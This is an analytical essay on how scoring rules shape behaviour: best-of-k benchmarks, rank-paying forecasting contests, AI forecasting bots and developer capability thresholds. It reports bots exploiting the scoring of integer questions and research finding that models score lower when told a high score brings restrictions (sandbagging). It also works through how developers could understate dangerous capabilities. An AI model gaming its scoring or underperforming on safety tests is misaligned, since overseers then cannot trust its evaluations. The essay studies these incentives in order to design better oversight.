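The match is exact only for two attempts and two candidates. With four attempts, the best r is about 53%, and with eight it is 51%, so the mix of answers makes the model look less sure than it is. Having more candidates makes the model look more sure than it is. For three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best strategy under best-of-two scoring is to give them about 61%, 35% and 3% of the time.

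Requiring both attempts to be right gives an expected score of 0.6r² + 0.4(1 − r)², which is lowest at r = 0.4 and rises on both sides. The best policy is always to answer A, which scores 0.60. But training moves in small steps, so a model that starts out choosing A less than 40% of the time would improve its score by choosing A less often. It would end up always giving the less likely answer, which scores 0.40. This doesn't happen when a single attempt is scored, because choosing A more often always raises the expected score.

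Other failures have nothing to do with choosing between candidates. A model may know how to solve a problem and still slip now and then. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k.

Here more skill always raises both scores, but they put very different values on it. A small increase in p raises the first score k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, and the second kp^(k−1) times as much. For four attempts:

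| Chance per attempt | Best of four | Value of a small gain | All four | Value of a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 2.92 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.66 | 2.92 |

Training on the best of four attempts therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and does almost nothing to raise reliability from 90% to 99%. If all four attempts must pass instead, training concentrates on problems the model usually solves and provides almost no reinforcement on those it is just beginning to solve.

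The appropriate score depends on how the attempts are used. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one correct attempt and loses little by discarding the rest. A company that uses a model to read invoices usually has no such checker. It gets one answer per invoice and needs nearly all of them to be right.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark for the second situation. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. A family counts as reliably solved only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

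The researchers tested 18 models. The top five got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% when one success in four was enough for a family. When they had to succeed consistently, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-of-four score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than on text.

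Small error rates account for part of these gaps. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time if its errors were independent. But two models with the same average can have very different consistent scores. An unsteady model with a 75% chance on every variant gets all four right 32% of the time. A model that always solves three variants but lacks the skill to solve the fourth never gets all four right.

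The exam is a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they also looked for failures that people would find surprising. Selecting prompts this way puts those five models at some disadvantage against newer ones.

The gap is also a poor target for developers. In the example with a 60% belief, a model that picks A 60% of the time scores 0.76 on best-of-two and 0.28 when both must be right, a gap of 48 points. If it always answers A, both scores are 0.60 and the gap disappears, although the model knows no more about the question. The consistent score is harder to improve this way, because repeating a wrong answer earns nothing. It still doesn't reward caution, since a model that admits it can't make out one of the four pictures gets no credit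 for the whole family, just as if it had guessed wrong.

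## Forecasting contests that pay only the top places

A contest that pays only the best entrant rewards entrants for differing from one another, just as a score that counts the best of several attempts rewards a model for varying its answers. Organizers often rank entrants by a strictly proper score such as the Brier score, but a prize for first place is a threshold payoff, because an entrant gets the whole prize for beating the best rival's score and nothing otherwise.

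Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the one with the lowest Brier penalty wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all ten say 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them says 90% instead, her penalty is 0.01 against the others' 0.09 if the event happens, and 0.81 against their 0.49 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25, but her chance of winning rises from 10% to 70%.

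The other nine can reason the same way. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%. The seven share a 70% chance of the prize and the three share a 30% chance, so everyone wins 10% of the time and nobody gains by switching. Anyone who went back to reporting 70% would never win. The ten reports still average 70%, but a reader who saw only one would learn almost nothing about the event.

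Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyze a milder case, in which each of two forecasters receives a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, which makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value. They also show how a decision maker who knows about the competition can revise the reports.

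*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf said he modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

A small distortion sometimes improves a forecaster's chance of winning more than an extreme one. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters who know only that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one says slightly less than 0.5 and the others still say 0.5, that forecaster wins almost half the time, but would win only a quarter of the time by saying 0.

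### Why the gain shrinks with more questions

Each time the tenth forecaster says 90% instead of 70%, she adds 0.04 to her expected penalty, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of questions. The effect of luck grows only with its square root. If she exaggerates on 100 such questions, she ends up 4 points behind her honest rivals on average, and luck typically moves the gap by only about 1.8 points. Her chance of winning against nine honest rivals, on independent questions, is:

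| Questions | Always says 70% | Always says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 50 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

A cleverer forecaster would exaggerate on only one question. If the ten forecasters agreed on every other question, that one would decide the contest, and she would win 70% of the time however many questions there were. But real forecasters disagree, so their total scores spread out as questions are added, and an extra 0.08 on one question rarely changes who wins.

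In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests that pay only the top places. In a contest with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them reached the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% if the winners were drawn at random. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

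In simulations with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their least certain forecast to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest forecasters of the same skill were the least likely of the four types simulated, behind even unskilled forecasters, who sometimes got lucky. When there are many entrants, risk-taking can remain an advantage over more questions. With 100 entrants and 30 numerical questions, the forecaster who knew the true distribution reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some whose central estimates were slightly off did so about 15% of the time.

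### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can be strictly proper. On a single question, once the rivals' reports are fixed, a report can win whatever happens, win only if the event happens, win only if it doesn't, or never win. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must give her the same chance of winning, and the honest one can't always beat all the others. A contest can still be weakly proper, which means that nobody gains by lying. For example, organizers could always give the prize to the oldest entrant, but entrants would then have no reason to think about the question.

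Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

The other forecasters' average is outside her control, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her own expected score, which means reporting honestly. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. For the tenth forecaster in the first example, the two kinds of contest give:

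| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 30% | 9.9% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 70% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 70% | 9.1% |

The lottery also works for forecasters who dislike risk, because they can only win or not win, and everyone prefers a higher chance of winning.

Other ways of making the chances add up to 1 can still reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If organizers divided each score by the total of all the scores, the tenth forecaster would do best by saying about 58.5%. The total is smaller when the event doesn't happen, so each point earned in that case gives a larger share of the prize.

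The lottery often picks the wrong winner. If one forecaster knew for certain what would happen and the other nine said 70%, she would always win an ordinary contest but would win the lottery only 12.1% of the time. With n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, or 20% here. For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no other strictly honest contest is better at picking the more accurate one. The lottery also gives forecasters little reason to do research, since even perfect knowledge adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of winning.

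For contests with many independent questions, they propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning slowly approaches 100% as questions are added. The forecaster who knows every answer would need more than 2,000 questions like the one above for a 95% chance of beating nine rivals who always say 70%. The lotteries also give forecasters a reason to be honest only if they believe the questions are unrelated.

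Organizers may care more about the combined forecast than about honest individual ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they note that some other methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

### What forecasting sites have fixed

Good Judgment Open's improper rule has nothing to do with rank. It comes from averaging the Brier penalty over the days a question is open, as Sempere and Lawsen explain. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and the answer is no. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says x for those two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected penalty of

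0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²,

which is lowest when x is 74%, although her belief is 10%. The repair is to weight the first two weeks as 2/52 of the score in both cases.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. The company had raised it during the US government research program for which it developed its methods, but other participants voted against correcting it. Its in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule. It is unclear whether the public site has changed its rule since 2021.

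Metaculus, another public forecasting site, has changed more. In 2021, its tournaments paid the top few places. According to Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*, new tournaments rank forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and pay them in proportion to the square of that sum. A Peer score compares the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome with the other forecasters' logarithms, and a forecaster of average accuracy scores zero. Someone whose total is 10% higher than a rival's therefore earns 21% more, whatever their ranks.

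Squaring still rewards risk a little, because it raises the value of a high total more than it lowers the value of a low one. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, as everyone else does, but says 90%. She gains about 25 points if it happens and loses about 110 if it doesn't, an average loss of about 15. This raises her expected winnings only if she expects fewer than about 130 points from her other questions. Forecasters near the top usually expect far more, so exaggerating lowers their expected winnings.

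Sempere and Lawsen also found that competition discouraged forecasters from sharing information. Nine of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast on, and one of the leaders reported commenting less after realizing that sharing didn't benefit them. Metaculus now awards medals for comments and announced that part of the $5,000 Metaculus Cup prize would go to the ten best comments. These awards give forecasters a reason to comment, but sharing information still helps their rivals.

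Forecasters probably still have an incentive to copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen point out that, under a summed relative score, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does better by entering the crowd's average than by skipping it. Metaculus' crowd forecast averages 14.8 Peer points and has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016, according to the site's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

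### AI systems at the top of the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

The Cup is open to people and bots, but Metaculus does not let bots win its prizes. Metaculus's rules apply the standard payout formula unless a contest's page says otherwise, so the human entrants presumably earn money in proportion to their squared totals. For a company that sells forecasts, the reward is the publicity from placing high, and first place may bring much more of it than second. Sempere and Lawsen warn that correcting how prize money is awarded doesn't help when reputation matters more than the money, since forecasters can choose which results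 to publicize.

*FutureEval*, the Metaculus comparison of bots with professional forecasters, uses a payoff without such a jump. It averages the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a gap of that size means the bots gave it about 69.8%. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. The bots also compete among themselves for $50,000, presumably under the standard formula.

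Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, so the two contests' results seem to conflict on who forecasts best. But the contests had different entrants and scored forecasts differently. The Cup averages scores over time, which rewards quick updates, and a program can check the news at any hour. *FutureEval* scores a single forecast, made by the time the question closes.

A high place also partly reflects how many questions an entrant answered. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom third of that group. Luck also affects the rankings. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the ten leading bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, but the uncertainty interval for each was about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus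 could not clearly separate them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests.

Even a bot that earns a top place without luck may be poorly calibrated. Suppose half of all events happen, and one bot forecasts 50% every time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A second bot always forecasts 95% or 5%. The events it gives 95% happen 90% of the time, and those it gives 5% happen 10% of the time, so it is overconfident. It would still beat the first bot by about 35 points per question, because its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

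Some bot makers have exploited the scoring of numerical questions whose answers could only be whole numbers. The scoring treated the answers as continuous, so they could raise their scores by putting all their probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, without making the forecasts more accurate. Humans couldn't easily do this because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus switches such questions to a different format when it discovers the problem.

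It is harder to tell whether bots exaggerate their forecasts to win a top place. In the Metaculus survey, bot makers disagreed about "extremizing", or moving a model's forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. A maker might do this to gain rank or to correct forecasts that were too cautious. A better test would be to run the same bot under a rank prize and under an average score, and compare its forecasts.

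### Rank as a training reward

Developers training forecasting models can avoid rank prizes by rewarding each forecast with a proper score. Turtel and colleagues subtracted each group's average reward, which is the same adjustment that makes honest forecasting the best strategy in the lottery. Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates much the same problem as dividing by the total score in the lottery, because the divisor depends on the outcome.

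Rewarding only the best forecast in each group would turn training into a contest for first place. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast has the best Brier score if the event happens, and the 60% forecast does if it doesn't. Training would therefore reward the 90% forecast on 70% of such questions and the 60% forecast on the rest, but never the correct forecast of 70%.

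## Capability thresholds that make a high score costly

A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score, because safety policies and laws impose duties, delays or restrictions when results exceed a threshold. On most benchmarks, by contrast, developers want the best score they can get, as forecasters do in a contest.

Many developers have written such thresholds into their own policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, these policies specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

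### What crossing a line triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known types of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new types. Anthropic promises filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures at the lower threshold, and protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses at the higher one.

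Another threshold concerns AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Once it is met, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report with significant redactions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies only while Anthropic keeps its lead.

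Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attached more abrupt consequences to reaching a capability threshold. The first, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A 2025 version let the company release a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

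The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that built on such frameworks, sets its threshold by computing power and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

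### When honest testing pays

Suppose each point on a capability test is worth 1 to a developer, because customers pay for ability. A score of 60 or more triggers duties that cost 20. A developer that can hold its score at 59 then faces these payoffs:

| Score under thorough testing | Payoff if the developer shows it | Payoff from showing 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 41 | 59 |
| 70 | 50 | 59 |
| 79 | 59 | 59 |
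| 85 | 65 | 59 |

For a model that would score 61 if tested honestly, the two points above 59 add 2 to the developer's payoff, but crossing the threshold subtracts 20. Honest testing would benefit the developer only if those two points were worth more than 10 each. At the usual value of 1 per point, a model has to score above 79 before its developer gains by showing the real result.

The table assumes that the developer gives up whatever ability it doesn't show, perhaps by releasing a weaker model. If customers get the full model anyway, the developer loses nothing by scoring low. It collects the gain from ability past the line either way, so however large that gain is, only the risk of discovery can give it a reason to test honestly. If a developer that gets caught must take on the duties and pay a fine, the fine has to exceed 60 when the chance of discovery is 25%, and 180 when it is 10%.

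The duties that come with a high score can be burdensome. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

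### Developers and models as underclaimers

*AI Sandbagging* points out that either the developer or the AI system itself may have an incentive for tests to understate what the system can do. These two cases need different evidence.

A developer can get a lower score without falsifying anything by testing quickly, because models often do better with more attempts or more time to reason. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantially underestimating the models to be low. The lapse shows that even a developer that publishes its mistakes can test too weakly, though it doesn't show a motive.

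A developer can also keep testing until a result falls below the threshold. Suppose three reasonable test designs each have an independent 70% chance of showing that a dangerous model has crossed the threshold. If the developer commits to one design beforehand, it misses the model 30% of the time. If it tries all three and accepts any result below the threshold, it misses the model 66% of the time. Committing in advance prevents this, but the developer can still choose a weak design.

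A model could understate its capabilities even if its developer wants an accurate result. Researchers have found that some models score lower when told that a high score will bring restrictions. Those experiments show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it affects real safety tests. The payoff table also doesn't automatically apply to a model, because duties and delays matter to a model only if training has given it a preference about them, much as reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader.

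### Anthropic's judgements in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) puts the model above the lower biology threshold and below the higher one. Anthropic made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In November, it concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

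Both results were the less burdensome ones for Anthropic, but honest testing would give the same result for a model that is below the threshold. The incentive to understate a model's capabilities is also weaker than it would have been under the old policy, because crossing the higher threshold now mainly extends existing protections to more uses. This makes it easier to report honestly that a model has crossed the threshold, but it also means the threshold requires less of Anthropic.

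A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised the higher biology threshold in May 2026, saying the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. The change may well be an improvement, but it makes judgements from before and after May hard to compare.

For AI research, Anthropic reached the more burdensome conclusion, that it had met its capability threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, the company told investors it had met the current threshold. It based this on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from existing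 models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that the model alone had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

Anthropic doesn't always choose the answer that brings the fewest duties, but a prospectus creates other incentives. A company selling shares risks lawsuits if it hides important facts, and some investors may welcome faster progress. Those incentives could offset the added duties of crossing the threshold, so this case is weak evidence of what a developer would do when only the safety duties are at stake.

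### Why training below 10^26 operations proves little

A model's training operations are easier to count than its dangerous abilities, but the count is a rough guide to those abilities. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that efforts to regulate advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable through larger training runs, while companies have been turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering.

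*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. The figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding a legal threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives ordinary reasons for smaller training runs across the industry: reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, and companies invested heavily in efficiency.

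Better evidence of avoidance would be many training runs just below 10^26 and few just above it, or internal documents citing the law as a reason for a model's size. Even without avoidance, the figure points to a problem with the law, because a 10^26 threshold can miss frontier models.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measurement of the model itself.

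Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next),

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as unsure as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens.

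OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

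Such a limit could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

The loss is a negative logarithmic score, so it is strictly proper, and a developer that wants the lowest loss has an incentive to make its model's predictions as accurate as possible. But if there is a limit, better predictions near it can trigger a halt, so the developer may gain from a model that predicts worse than it could.

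Kaplan replied on December 4 that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the first problem with a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would easily notice this case but might miss others. A developer might also change its training method for good reasons, which would make it unclear what counts as gaming.

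Comparisons between companies are difficult even when everyone is honest. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. The loss per token is 1.00 if one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 0.77 if the other's splits it into 130. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Each company also uses its own code as the test, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

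The omission of later training is harder to fix. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Kaplan's figures give them capability scores of 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 has roughly the same loss and a score of 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

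In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

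Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods during a limit without using them, so a company could catch up quickly once it broke the limit or the limit ended. They still favor the proposal because a temporary delay provides more time and later versions could cover more.

### What a clear line is good for

A flawed threshold may still be better than none. Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity threshold less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, because the threshold is a specific number. Outsiders can see whether a company has passed it, and the company has to decide what to do when it reaches it. Without a threshold, a company can put off that decision with each new model.

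Anthropic's current policy relies more on arguments for safety and doesn't specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company says it can't yet give that detail in advance. Leaving the tests unspecified keeps a bad test from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

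A clear threshold is easiest to justify when faking a low score would hurt the developer and the duties it triggers are worth having even if the threshold is slightly misplaced. Perplexity only partly meets the first condition, because a model can predict text less well and still be just as useful a product.

### Safety margins and gradual duties

An overseer can allow for some underclaiming by setting the threshold below the level where danger begins. Suppose that in the example above, danger begins at 60, but the overseer sets the threshold at 40. A developer whose model would score 50 earns 30 by showing 50 and 39 by showing 39, so it underclaims. A developer whose model would score 60 earns 40 by showing 60, which is more than the 39 it would earn by underclaiming. Every dangerous model therefore gets the safeguards, although some of the scores are too low. Similarly, raising the bar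 for permission to act can sort agents correctly even though they exaggerate. The margin between the threshold and the danger level has to equal the cost of the duties divided by the value of a point.

The burden of the duties could instead rise gradually, by 0.8 for each point above a score of 35, until it reaches the full 20 at a score of 60. Each extra point would still leave the developer 0.2 better off, so it would have no reason to underclaim. The drawback is that developers of harmless models would now bear part of the burden, such as 12 for a model that scores 50.

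Some duties, such as pausing a training run, can't be imposed gradually. But Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

Neither repair works if the developer can lower the score without giving up any value, because even a small duty is then worth avoiding. A margin can still help if weak testing lowers scores by a limited amount. For example, if testing never understates a score by more than 10 points, a threshold of 50 catches every model whose true score is at least 60. Setting the margin requires knowing that limit. Anthropic's policy once called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company reported in 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

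Another option is to impose a requirement regardless of the test result. When it became hard to rule out that a model had reached the AI research threshold, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company has to write the report even if a model scores low, so it has less to gain from a low score.

### Testing by outsiders

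Independent testers can raise the chance of discovery. In the example where customers get the full model, raising that chance from 10% to 50% cuts the fine needed to make honest testing worthwhile from 180 to 20. Testers who don't depend on the developer for their income also have less reason to stop at a convenient result. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

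Outside reviewers are limited mainly by access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions, but the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal tests. Reviewers in this position can more easily find faults in the developer's reasoning than learn what a better test would have shown. OpenAI's perplexity proposal has a bigger gap because, according to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier.

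### Tests the developer can't predict

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether evaluators should keep their tests secret. It studies the more common situation in which developers want high scores. The paper assumes that an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and that the developer may know others. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tests and calculate scores. The developer then picks a model, after which the evaluator draws the tests and publishes the score.

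A fixed, published set of tests provably can't guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out tasks that matter. In simulations, each model has a limited budget, so the squares of its skill levels can add up to at most 1. Suppose eight skills matter equally and the published tests cover four. The developer gets the highest test score by setting those four to 0.5 and the rest to zero, which gives an average of 0.25 across all eight. Spreading the budget evenly would bring every skill to about 0.35.

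If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer should prepare for everything it thinks might come up. The possible loss to society then depends on the gap between what the developer expects and what matters. The developer can even improve skills the evaluator has never thought of, if it knows about them and believes the evaluator might test them.

Secrecy wears off with use, because each published test tells the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to

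m/(m + N),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. With one per round, it reaches only 11%. But a score based on one task is very noisy, and its variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of tasks.

The evaluator can offset the leak by finding gaps in its tests, for example through incident reports, and changing its questions. If it changes a tenth of its test mix each round, and scores on the 400 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula for balancing noise against leakage gives about three or four tasks per round.

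Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on the MMLU-Pro exam. The simulation had eight underlying skills, and the evaluator could see four of them. With random tests, a simulated developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome for society. Published tests left a gap no matter how many the evaluator used. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tests, but peaked and then fell if it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. They didn't observe real companies, whose beliefs about future tests may be hard to measure.

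The proof doesn't cover developers who want low scores, but part of the reasoning still applies. A developer that knows which tests decide whether a model crosses the threshold could weaken the model on those tests alone. If it doesn't know, it has to weaken the model across the whole subject, which may actually make the model safer. Secret questions don't prevent weak testing, which lowers the score whatever the questions are, so they work best when an outsider also runs the tests.

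Secrecy also makes results harder for the public to check, and a company facing a costly delay would have good reason to ask which tests its model had failed. Keeping the tests fresh takes work too. According to Truong and colleagues, the HELM collection added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.
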